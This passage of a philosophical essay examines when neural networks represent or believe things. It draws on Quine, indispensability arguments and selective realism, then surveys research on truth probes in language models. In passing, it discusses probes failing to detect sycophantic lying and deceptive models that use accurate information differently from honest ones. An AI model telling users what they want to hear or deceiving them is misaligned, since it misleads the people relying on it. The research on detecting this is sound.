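for each pair of neighbours and then keeping only the largest result. It uses two weights, −1 and 1, at all seven positions. For the row (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5), the differences are (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the output is 5. If the edge moves two places to the right, the differences are (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0) and the output is still 5.

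This network gives the same output wherever an edge appears, so it presupposes that the edge's position doesn't matter for the task. That is true if the task is to detect whether there is an edge, but the network can't tell whether the edge is in the left half of the row. No activation has the content that position doesn't matter. The seven differences are about brightness at particular places, and the presupposition comes from using the same weights everywhere and then discarding the position of the largest result. In Cummins's terms, it is inexplicit information in a rule that the network executes.

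A network could learn indifference to position without a designer building it in. If it had separate weights for each position, training on examples with edges in every position could make those weights nearly identical, but no activation would represent the indifference. Showing that an assumption was learned therefore doesn't show whether the system represents or presupposes it, which is why the training experiments on human vision don't settle the dispute.

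Some philosophers would say that such a network has tacit knowledge of a rule. On Martin Davies's account, roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single causal structure in it explains all the behaviour the rule covers. The two shared weights are such a structure, but seven separately learned pairs of weights are not, even if they produce the same outputs. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies Davies's account to language models and sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Used this way, the term "tacit knowledge" can describe what the wiring explains without implying that the network has a belief about position.

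BERT's number state, by contrast, varies from sentence to sentence, and Hao and Linzen could usually reverse BERT's choice of verb by editing that state without changing any weights. This suggests a test for whether a network represents p on a given occasion or only presupposes it. With the weights fixed, researchers check whether some activation differs between inputs where p is true and inputs where it is false. They then change only that activation and check whether later processing goes on as it would if p had the opposite truth value. The number state passes both parts, but indifference to position fails because no activation varies with it. Removing that indifference requires changing the weights or the way the network combines its results, which makes a different mechanism.

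Something can be represented even if it fails the test, because some representations rarely vary. A thermostat's setting may stay at 20 degrees for years and still represent the target temperature. For settings like this, the second part of the test matters more. If researchers found one component that held the setting, and changing only that component made every process that relied on the setting change appropriately, they would have good reason to call the setting a representation.

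In the model of shaded discs, the assumed light direction μ is the same for every image. If the brain stores this assumption in one component that both shape and lightness judgements use, the assumption is like the thermostat's setting, and Rescorla's description is better. If it is spread through the separate connections for each task, it is like indifference to position, and Orlandi's description is better. The transfer to lightness favours a shared component, and the failure to transfer to visual search counts against one, but neither experiment located such a component or changed it directly.

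What a network needs to represent also depends on what varies in its surroundings. Suppose engineers train a network to tell bumps from dents using pictures in which the light always comes from above. It can succeed by treating a bright upper edge as the sign of a bump, without any state for the light's direction. If the engineers move the lamp from picture to picture and leave shadows that show where it is, that shortcut fails. The network now has to use the shadows to interpret the shading, and a state that tracked the lamp's direction would be one way to do this. If researchers found such a state, they could edit it to indicate light from below and see whether the network then classified bumps as dents.

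## Working posits and commitments to existence

Suppose researchers find a state that tracks the lamp, and the network can't tell bumps from dents without it. The network still may not be committed to there being a lamp. Philosophers of science face a similar question about human theories. They have long disagreed about when a theory's success is a reason to believe in its posits, which are the entities or claims it brings in to make its predictions.

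Two questions about a neural network are easy to confuse. One is whether using the state commits the network to the existence of a lamp. The other is whether researchers who say that the network believes there is a lamp commit themselves to the existence of beliefs inside the network. The answers can differ. One researcher might be certain that the lamp exists but doubt that the network has any view about it. Another might hold that some chatbot really believes in ghosts, which commits the researcher to the existence of beliefs but not of ghosts.

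### Quine's criterion

In 1948 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a way to tell what a theory requires to exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains, one first writes the theory in a simple logical language that has variables and predicates but no names. "There are electrons" becomes

∃x Electron(x)

which means that at least one thing x is an electron. A theory is committed to a kind of thing if the theory can't be true unless its variables range over at least one thing of that kind. This sentence therefore commits a theory to electrons, though not to any particular electron.

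Few theories are written in formal logic, so Quine sometimes extended the test to theories in ordinary language. Under the extended test, such a theory is committed to something only if every acceptable translation of it into logic is committed to that thing. For example, "The average family has 1.8 children" doesn't commit us to the existence of an average family, because "There are 1.8 times as many children as families" gives the same information without mentioning one.

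The criterion only identifies what a theory is committed to. A theory that includes the sentence "There are centaurs" is committed to centaurs, but anyone can point this out without believing in centaurs. People take on a theory's commitments by accepting the theory.

The criterion applies to quantified sentences, and a neural network has none. The lamp state is a vector, and nothing in the vector settles whether to translate it as "There is a lamp on the left", "Light is coming from the left" or "Bumps have bright left edges". Only the first translation requires a lamp to exist. Researchers could write out the network's entire computation in logic, but the variables would range over units and numbers, and the result would be the researchers' theory of the network, not a theory the network holds.

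A language model can print "There are electrons", and the criterion applies to that sentence. But language models also print ghost stories, so to attribute the sentence's commitment to the model, one would have to show that the model accepts what it prints. Much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

### Numbers, atoms and infinitely deep water

Quine and Hilary Putnam also used the idea of commitment to argue about what people ought to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives their argument two premises. The first is that we ought to believe in all and only the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories. The second is that mathematical entities, such as numbers, are indispensable to those theories. It follows that we ought to believe in numbers.

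An entity is indispensable here if every theory that does without it is unattractive, perhaps because the theory is too complicated or explains too little. An entity isn't dispensable just because some theory does without it, since a theorem of William Craig's implies that some theory always could.

Two doctrines support the first premise. Naturalism, the view that science is our guide to what exists, supports the "only". Confirmational holism, the view that evidence confirms a theory as a whole, supports the "all". Penelope Maddy objected that naturalists should respect what scientists do, and scientists don't treat their theories as wholes. They believe some indispensable parts, tolerate others and reject others.

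The standard analysis of water waves, for example, assumes that the water is infinitely deep. On that assumption, a wave of length λ travels at √(gλ/2π), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For waves 10 metres long, this gives 3.95 metres per second. The formula for water of depth d multiplies the quantity under the square root by tanh(2πd/λ), which gives 3.94 metres per second for the same waves in water 5 metres deep. Physicists routinely use the simpler formula without believing that the water is infinitely deep.

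Atoms are a more serious case, because scientists did come to believe in them. *On the question of realism* (Maddy, 2020) describes chemists and physicists around 1900 who already treated atomic theory as fundamental. Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, called the atomic hypothesis "an exceedingly useful aid to instruction and investigation" but warned against confusing the picture with reality.

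Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin set out to change this. Einstein worked out how far a tiny particle suspended in a liquid should wander if randomly moving molecules keep striking it. The typical distance grows with the square root of the time, so a particle that wanders 7 micrometres in one minute should wander about 14 in four. Perrin made suitable particles and measured their movements, which matched Einstein's predictions. Ostwald then changed his mind. Atoms were already indispensable before these experiments, so Maddy concludes that indispensability alone doesn't establish that something exists.

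Even then, Perrin's results didn't support everything in his theory. He modelled molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres. On Maddy's reading, the experiments confirmed that matter is made of particles in random motion, but not that the particles fit this description.

According to Anderson's *Indispensability and Naturalism* (2001), Mark Colyvan, who defends the indispensability argument, thinks Maddy relies on an unsatisfactory conception of naturalism. More commonly, defenders narrow the argument's first premise, so that belief in an entity is justified only if the entity is indispensable to explanation. Their favourite example is the North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years. A predator with a four-year cycle would coincide with 12-year cicadas every 12 years, but with 13-year cicadas only every 52 years. If this is why the cicadas evolved these life cycles, the explanation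 depends on a fact about prime numbers.

Idealisations such as infinite depth help with explanations too, so realists need a reason not to believe in them as well. Baron (2016), in *The explanatory dispensability of idealizations*, suggests that idealisations add to a theory's explanatory power without themselves explaining the phenomena. That seems right for the waves, whose speed depends on the water being deep compared with their length. But realists who give this reply accept Maddy's main point that a posit's being needed is not enough, and they must also say what it is needed for. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, raises a related difficulty for holists, who must say when evidence that confirms a whole hypothesis also confirms its parts.

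### The ether and working posits

Scientific realists usually argue that it would be a miracle if false theories made such good predictions. In 1981 Larry Laudan answered with a list of past theories that had succeeded even though their central posits don't exist. The resulting argument, known as the pessimistic induction, is that because so many successful theories turned out to be false, we should expect ours to be false too.

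One of Laudan's best cases is the luminiferous ether, a substance once thought to fill all of space. In the early nineteenth century Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves in this ether. Although the ether does not exist, the theory correctly predicted that a round object's shadow would have a bright spot in the middle, which nobody had yet observed.

Philip Kitcher responded by dividing a theory's posits into two kinds. Working posits are those that the derivation of a successful prediction actually uses. Presuppositional posits, which he later called "idle wheels", are those that scientists think they need although the derivation would go through without them. Egg's *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?* quotes Kitcher's verdict that Fresnel could have given his explanations and predictions without the ether. Fresnel's derivations relied on the equations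 for the waves, which later physicists largely kept. On this view, known as selective realism, a theory's success is a reason to believe only its working posits.

Unlike the presuppositions of a mechanism, Kitcher's presuppositional posits can be false without causing any failure, as the ether was.

### Vickers on claims that do too much

Selective realists still face cases in which a derivation really does use a false posit. Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, argues that even a working posit may not deserve belief ("PMI" stands for pessimistic meta-induction, another name for Laudan's argument). The reasoning goes as follows:

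1. A scientist uses a posit P to derive a successful prediction, and simply deleting P would wreck the derivation.
2. P entails a weaker claim, P*.
3. P*, together with the other assumptions, is enough for the same step.
4. P does its work in the derivation solely in virtue of entailing P*.

When all four hold, the success is no reason to believe whatever P adds to P*.

A doctor might assume that a patient has the adenovirus, because it is going around the neighbourhood, and correctly predict how the symptoms will develop, even though the patient has a different cold virus. The prediction's success isn't miraculous, since it depended only on the claim that the patient has one of the cold viruses. In another example, which Vickers adapts from Juha Saatsi, someone predicts that a crowded lift won't move because they falsely believe it is 50 kilograms overweight. The lift is overweight by a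 different amount, but the prediction depended only on its being too heavy.

The historical case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which correctly predicted the light that ionised helium gives off. Bohr assumed

H: the electron orbits the nucleus at specific energies, along certain allowed paths.

Physicists now reject such paths. But H entails

H*: the electron can only have certain specific energies.

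The allowed energies for ionised helium are −54.4/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the electron drops from n = 4 to n = 3, the ion emits the difference, 6.04 − 3.40 = 2.64 electronvolts, as blue light with a wavelength of about 469 nanometres. This calculation doesn't use the electron's path. Bohr used orbits to get the energies, but Vickers cites a reduced derivation by John Norton in which orbits appear only where the theory has to match classical physics.

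The assumption that the sea is bottomless works the same way. It entails that the water is deeper than half a wavelength, which is enough to predict the speed of the waves almost exactly.

Vickers doesn't claim that we should believe H*, since something even weaker might be enough. To answer Laudan's argument, a realist has to show only that Bohr's success was no reason to believe H. So a working posit need not be an existence-committing one, meaning one whose use commits the user to the existence of what is posited.

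### Disjunctions and joint posits

There must be some restriction on which weaker claims count. In classical logic, any claim P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is. For example, "The lift is 50 kilograms overweight" entails "The lift is 50 kilograms overweight or the power is off". Either condition would stop the lift, so the disjunction is enough to predict that it won't move. Without a restriction, a realist could disown any embarrassing posit by adding a suitable Q.

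Vickers's answer is the phrase "in virtue of" in the last step. The person at the lift never thought about the power, so it makes no sense to say that their assumption worked because it entailed something about the power. Vickers concedes that explaining "in virtue of" fully would lead into difficult metaphysics. (Fodor's disjunction problem about what a state represents is a relative of this one.)

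Vickers leaves another difficulty for future work, which is that a prediction may still follow if we weaken either of two assumptions, but not if we weaken both as far. This matters for networks because their states work together. Suppose a lift can carry 500 kilograms, and someone predicts that it will be overloaded because they assume the passengers weigh 400 and their luggage 200. The prediction would still follow if they assumed only that the passengers weigh at least 310, or kept that figure at 400 and assumed only that the luggage weighs at least 110. But the two weaker assumptions together guarantee only 420 kilograms, which the lift can carry. Each original assumption contains more than the prediction needs, but the derivation doesn't determine which one to weaken.

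### Hindsight and the target of explanation

Kyle Stanford objects that selective realists identify working posits in hindsight. They use today's theory to decide which parts of Fresnel's theory were responsible for its success, then use the same theory to check whether those parts were true. This almost guarantees that the two judgments agree, and their agreement doesn't help us decide which parts of today's theories to believe.

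Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, replies that agreement isn't quite guaranteed, because the parts that survive might fail to explain the old theory's success. Peters accepts, though, that realists should be able to pick out the essential parts in advance. But *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft book chapter, finds no way to identify a theory's indispensable parts when someone proposes it, and cites Sadi Carnot's 1824 work on heat engines as a case where this is hard even in retrospect.

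Vickers thinks the negative task, identifying the posits a derivation doesn't need, is easier. Even if Bohr couldn't conceive of an electron having fixed energies without fixed orbits, he could have checked the derivation line by line and noticed that the orbits were redundant. His reason for believing in the energies would then have been their predictive success, while his reason for believing in the orbits would have been separate and weaker.

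Peters doubts that examining derivations is the right way to identify working posits. If we may replace any posit with something weaker that follows from it, we can keep going until only the observations are left. If we keep everything that scientists used, we keep far too much, including ideas they tried and abandoned. In 2013, Vickers tried to avoid the first problem by preserving the steps at which several posits combine to yield a new claim. Peters objects that accidents, such as how much physical intuition the scientist has, can affect which posits combine in a derivation.

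The deeper objection is that realists should not examine derivations one at a time. Explaining why particles jitter in a liquid requires only that atoms act as mechanical objects, and explaining why elements combine in fixed proportions requires only that atoms have chemical properties. Neither derivation needs the claim that the same atoms do both, so a realist who examines each separately will discard that claim. Yet it explains why atomic theory succeeds in so many areas.

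Peters therefore proposes a test of unification that can be applied without consulting a later theory. One starts with a list of confirmed observations and adds a posit whenever it entails more items already on the list than were needed to construct it. In Fresnel's theory, the claim that light consists of transverse waves passes because it accounts for several laws at once, but the ether fails because it adds no further successful predictions.

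Egg asks instead whether scientists have found that a posit has effects. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to account for energy that seemed to vanish in a kind of radioactive decay. Enrico Fermi built a successful theory on it, and by 1948 nearly every physicist in the field found the neutrino useful, though not all of them would say they believed in it. In the mid-1950s Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the particles produced when neutrinos hit protons, and tested other possible causes of their signals. Egg thinks realism about neutrinos became reasonable at that point. Stanford objects that scientists also gave a causal role to posits they later discarded, such as caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Egg answers that a causal role counts only if the posit brings about an event that would not otherwise have happened, but admits to not having examined Stanford's cases in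 detail.

### Paris and the next word

Vickers's argument can be extended to networks by analogy. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and researchers find a state that this success depends on. They might read the state as "Paris is the capital of France" or as "Text like this usually continues with 'Paris'". If both readings explain the model's success equally well, the success supports only the less demanding one, which is about text. The general rule, which can be called the rule of the weakest sufficient content, is that a network's success at some tasks is evidence for no more content than is needed to explain that success.

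The rule also applies to BERT's number state. Reading the state as "a plural verb comes next" explains its effect on the verb just as well as reading it as "the subject is plural", which is another reason to test whether the state also affects later pronouns.

Stanford's worry about hindsight also has a counterpart in research on neural networks. Researchers already know that Paris is the capital of France. If they look for a state that goes with this fact, label it with the fact, and then credit the model with knowledge because the label is true, their conclusion is based mostly on their own knowledge. They can guard against this by writing down what each interpretation of the state predicts before they run the experiment.

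One such experiment would copy the move from H to H*. Researchers could collect prompts that end in "Paris" for many different reasons, average their activations, and substitute the average for the activation for "The capital of France is". The average should keep the information that "Paris" comes next but lose most of the information about why. If the model still did just as well on every task that uses the state, the lost information would not have been contributing to its performance.

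A transfer test would check whether the state affects tasks that researchers didn't use to find it. Elliott Sober's objection to the indispensability argument explains why this matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Sober holds that evidence confirms a hypothesis only relative to its competitors, so results that all the competitors predict can't favour one of them. Imagine that researchers edit the state so that the model names Lyon as the capital. The two readings then predict different answers to some further prompts:

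| Prompt after the edit | If the state concerns only the original wording | If the state concerns which city is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Lyon | Lyon |
| The French capital lies on a river called the | Seine | Rhône or Saône |
| The number of letters in the name of France's capital is | 5 | 4 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Paris |

The first prompt can't distinguish between the readings. The last is a control, because an edit that replaced "Paris" with "Lyon" everywhere would also change the answer about the tower's location. If the middle two answers changed and the answer about the tower did not, one state would account for results that otherwise need a separate rule for each wording. This applies Peters's unification test to a network. The opposite result would be weaker evidence, since the model might store the fact in several places or be bad at counting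 letters.

Othello-GPT's states for individual squares meet this standard fairly well. One disc can affect the legality of moves along several lines, so reading a state as "this square holds an opposing disc" replaces a list of rules about particular moves. But the network only predicts moves, so it has no other kind of task in which it could use these states.

A model that passed the transfer test might still be tracking only what people write. Someone could broaden the modest reading to "People write as though Paris were the capital of France", which predicts the same answers about rivers and letters. To rule this out, researchers need a task in which something other than text determines success. Suppose the same model also routes deliveries, and a customer sends a parcel to the French president's office. The van goes to Paris and delivers the parcel when the state is intact, but after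 the edit it goes to Lyon and the delivery fails. A claim about how people write explains the successful delivery only if we add that what they write about the capital is true.

A sceptic could still fall back on "Parcels for the French government go to Paris". The rule can't exclude this, because the weakest sufficient content always depends on which successes it has to explain. A wider range of tasks makes this move more awkward, since the sceptic needs a longer list of special claims to explain what one ordinary claim does.

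### Where the analogy fails

The doctor believes that the patient has adenovirus, but an observer who saw only the successful predictions and applied the rule would credit the doctor only with the belief that the patient has some cold virus. Watching the doctor order a test for adenovirus in particular would give the observer evidence of the more specific belief. So when success supports only the modest reading of a network's state, the stronger reading may still be correct.

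This happens because Vickers starts with a known content and interpretability researchers don't. Bohr wrote down what he assumed, so philosophers know the content of H and can ask whether his success was a reason to think it true. Nobody has written down the content of a network's state. Using the argument to choose between possible contents requires the further premise that the only good reason to attribute a content is that it helps explain success. A philosopher who thinks training history fixes content would reject that premise, and might assign the state a richer content than its present tasks require.

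The two readings of the Paris state also lack the relation Vickers describes, in which H entails H*. "Paris is the capital of France" entails nothing about text, since people could all be mistaken about France or write only about Spain. To derive the claim about text, one has to add that people often write about the French capital and usually get it right. The modest reading is less demanding only in that it requires less to be true of the world outside the text.

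Networks are easier to study than Bohr's theory in one respect. Vickers can only reason about which part of an assumption was responsible for the theory's success, and has to leave partly unexplained what it means to succeed "in virtue of" that part. Researchers can intervene on a network's state to find out which differences in it affect the result, though not what the state means.

### What the researchers' own posits commit them to

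Quine's criterion applies to the researchers because their theories consist of sentences. "The network has a belief about a lamp" becomes "There is an x such that x is a belief, the network has x, and x is about a lamp". Taken at face value, this commits them to the existence of beliefs. It need not commit them to the existence of a lamp, because they can treat "is about a lamp" as a single description of the belief. Similarly, someone can truthfully say that a child believes in ghosts even if there are no ghosts.

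Intervening on something inside a network gives researchers good reason to believe it exists. Egg quotes Ian Hacking's remark about electrons, "if you can spray them then they are real", and researchers can similarly add, subtract and reverse a direction. But as Richmond points out, manipulating a state doesn't show that it is a representation, and calling it a belief is a further claim.

Vickers's argument also applies to that further claim. Suppose researchers say that the network believes the light is coming from above, and correctly predict that it will classify a disc with a bright upper edge as a bump. Their prediction may have needed only the weaker claim that the network has a state which tracks the light's direction and which later layers use. If so, the prediction's success is evidence that the network has this state, but not that it has a belief. "Believes" could still be a convenient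 word, just as people who study waves find it convenient to call water "infinitely deep".

Researchers who want to avoid commitment to the existence of beliefs in a network can paraphrase claims about them as claims about activations and their effects. For a network that only sorts bumps from dents, the paraphrase seems to leave nothing out. This is less certain for a system that uses the same state to answer questions, make plans and correct itself, because a paraphrase would have to cover all those uses and how they affect one another.

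## Belief as an internal state

A person can believe, hope or imagine that it is raining. All three states represent rain, so believing something takes more than representing it. Representationalists hold that to believe that p is to have an internal state with the content p that plays the role of a belief. They sometimes picture this role as a "belief box", which holds the representations a person relies on as true.

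Someone who believes that it is raining is mistaken if it isn't. They will infer that the washing on the line is getting wet, and will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. They will usually give up the belief if they see a dry street. None of this has to be true of someone who is only imagining rain.

Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief combines internal representations with dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have the representations. They leave open whether the models have the dispositions, because that depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

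### A standard of truth

Any representation can be inaccurate, but inaccuracy is a fault only in some kinds, including beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of someone who falsely represents themselves as the head chef of a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this, but a belief in it is defective, even if it makes the person more confident in the kitchen.

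They use this difference to argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it has representations of the world. The function of its internal states is to help predict the training text. If the most efficient way to do this is to represent the world in a simplified and partly false way, those representations still do everything that training required, so truth isn't the standard for judging them. Representations that happen to be true have the same function, so they aren't beliefs either. By this argument, BERT has no beliefs about the subjects of its sentences, whatever its number state represents.

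Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth may become part of what some internal states are for. The same could happen if engineers connect the model to a camera or train it on text they chose because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough.

This argument is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about fine-tuning, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same weakness, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true, even when they are wrong. Another weakness is that fine-tuning preserves any state that helps to produce well-rated answers, including states that handle grammar or politeness. The argument therefore shows at most that a fine-tuned model could have beliefs. Researchers have to look at what each state does to find out which ones are beliefs.

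### States that are cut off from inference

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich described states that carry information and influence people's beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic states. In a standard example, English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is badly formed, and many linguists explain this by rules stored in the brain. Speakers aren't aware of these rules and can't reason with them. Suppose a speaker believes that if English follows a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Even if the speaker's brain stores that rule, the speaker won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Someone who believed that English follows the rule could conclude this immediately.

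Awareness is hard to test in a network, but isolation from inference is easier to test. Suppose a language model reads "The keys are in the drawer, and Anna takes one out", and researchers ask whether the drawer still contains a key. A system that believed there was more than one key could infer that it does. Researchers could edit the model's number state for "keys" from plural to singular and ask again. If the answer changed from yes to no, the state would be contributing to an inference about keys. If the edit changed only the model's choice of verbs and pronouns, the state would be isolated from inference and therefore subdoxastic.

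Most of the features that researchers have catalogued are probably subdoxastic. A neuron that detects the letters "diy" does a narrow job early in a longer process, as do the neurons in Othello-GPT that respond to patterns of three squares. Classifying them this way is still a guess, because researchers have tested few features for wider effects. The architecture itself doesn't isolate any feature, so a feature is isolated only if the later weights make no general use of it.

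Features connected with facts are better candidates for belief, though some are only partly integrated. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an edit that made the language model GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

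### Four criteria for a belief-like state

To find out what people really think, researchers can pay them for winning bets or making accurate forecasts. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four criteria for calling such a state belief-like:

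- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: its verdicts on related sentences fit together, and it covers combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model does well. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise begins by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But testing accuracy requires sentences already known to be true or false, and many other properties coincide with truth in those sentences. A probe that detects whether a claim is easy to verify online, or whether scientists accept it, could score just as well as one that detects truth.

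Requiring coherence rules out some features that only resemble beliefs, and researchers can test for it without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system that rates "even" as more likely than not must rate "odd" as less likely than not. Coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs, though, because a feature that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would be perfectly coherent, and one that tracked what most Westerners believe would be roughly coherent.

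Researchers can train a probe only on subjects where people know the answers, so they need uniformity to read a model's beliefs on subjects where people don't. This criterion has more to do with researchers' needs than the other criteria do. A network that tracked truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic might rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a network would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of truth.

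Use is required because a state might carry information about truth without affecting what the model does. It is harder to test whether a model uses information about truth than whether it uses information about grammatical number, because what a belief makes someone do depends on what else they think and want. Accurate information helps both an honest model and a deceptive one, but their outputs differ. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the state as a belief.

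All four criteria come in degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly accurate or coherent, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from a network. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold, but they think that the better a state meets the criteria, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

### A coherence test with numbers

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France". Exactly one of these sentences is true, so if the numbers are probabilities, they should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.7. A gambler with these degrees of confidence would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Paris is in France and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Only one ticket pays, so the gambler spends $1.70 to win $1 and loses 70 cents either way.

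The two scores also imply conflicting values for the original sentence. Its own score is 0.9, but a score of 0.8 for its negation implies only 0.2. The average is 0.55, close to the neutral value of 0.5. The probe may be responding to something the sentences share, such as the familiar pairing of Paris with France.

If the scores were 0.9 and 0.15, they would total 1.05, and averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.15 would give 0.875. The scores would still be slightly incoherent, but the reading would be usable. Scores of 0.1 for the true sentence and 0.9 for the false one would be perfectly coherent, because they total 1, but badly inaccurate.

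The same test applies to combinations. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was French", then its score for both being true must be between 0.7 and 0.8. A score outside this range doesn't show that the network is incoherent, because the probe might be misreading a coherent state.

### The search for a truth direction

Burns and colleagues used coherence to build a probe in 2022. They gave a language model pairs of statements that couldn't both be true, and looked for a direction whose scores for the two, p₁ and p₂, made this quantity as small as possible:

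(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises incoherence, and the second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a penalty of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13, whereas scores of 1 and 0 give a penalty of zero. The method didn't need statements labelled as true or false.

Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy instead. In 2023 they trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for labelled statements such as "Penguins can fly", and the networks achieved high accuracy. But Herrmann and Levinstein report that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Some probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, even after training on other negated statements. The probe that Burns and colleagues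 had built on coherence was also fragile.

Below-chance accuracy suggests that a probe is tracking a real feature, but not the one it was meant to detect. For example, a probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together will classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used more varied statements and found directions that separated true from false across several topics and sentence structures. When they pushed activations from "true" towards "false", the model became worse at classifying statements as true or false. However, the best direction for plain statements about cities seemed to differ from the best one for negated statements.

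In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". In a simple version, a probe's reading is

r = t(a + bs)

where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, s is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one, and a and b measure how much the probe picks up of each direction. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, a true plain sentence gets 1 and a false one gets −1. A true negated sentence gets −0.6 and a false one gets 0.6, so the probe is perfect on plain sentences and exactly backwards on negated ones.

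### Do truth probes generalise?

Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tested this by training four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions, in models from Llama-2-7B to the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the earlier paper found strong generalisation to simple logical variations of a statement, but weaker generalisation to general-knowledge benchmarks.

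Poulis and colleagues' own experiments show that a probe's success on negated statements depends heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe for plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from probing layers where the model had not finished processing "not".

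Other failures are harder to explain away. The same team tested Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and on claims about how many cities in a list were in a given country. Directions that separated true from false statements emerged later for these tasks and became unreliable when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions.

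*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether linear probes trained on one kind of truth work on others, using definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. The probes transferred well between most of these but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of cases together did well on each, so a general truth direction exists, although training on one kind may not find it.

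The format of the text seems to matter less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on plain statements to statements in a chat, and the probes scored 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. However, the paper cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

A probe can also test whether a model registers that its own answers are right. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary probes may learn shortcuts, such as answer length. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. They put "True" after half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, and "False" after the rest, so the probe could not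 succeed using only the answer or only the added word. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC of these probes first, then that of probes trained simply to label answers right or wrong.

| Model | TriviaQA, new questions | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
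| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The new method did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar question sets, but the two kinds of probe also used activations from different positions, which may explain part of the difference. A score of 0.57 or 0.68 is much too low for a good measure of a model's beliefs, though all three models are very small by the standards of late 2026.

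Bhandari and colleagues also found that non-linear probes usually beat linear ones, and concluded that a single direction misses some of the information. Their labels may partly explain the difference. Whether the added word is right depends on a combination of the word and the answer that no weighted sum can express, as with the colours of the discs in Othello-GPT. A linear probe would struggle with this task even if the model marked correct answers along a single direction.

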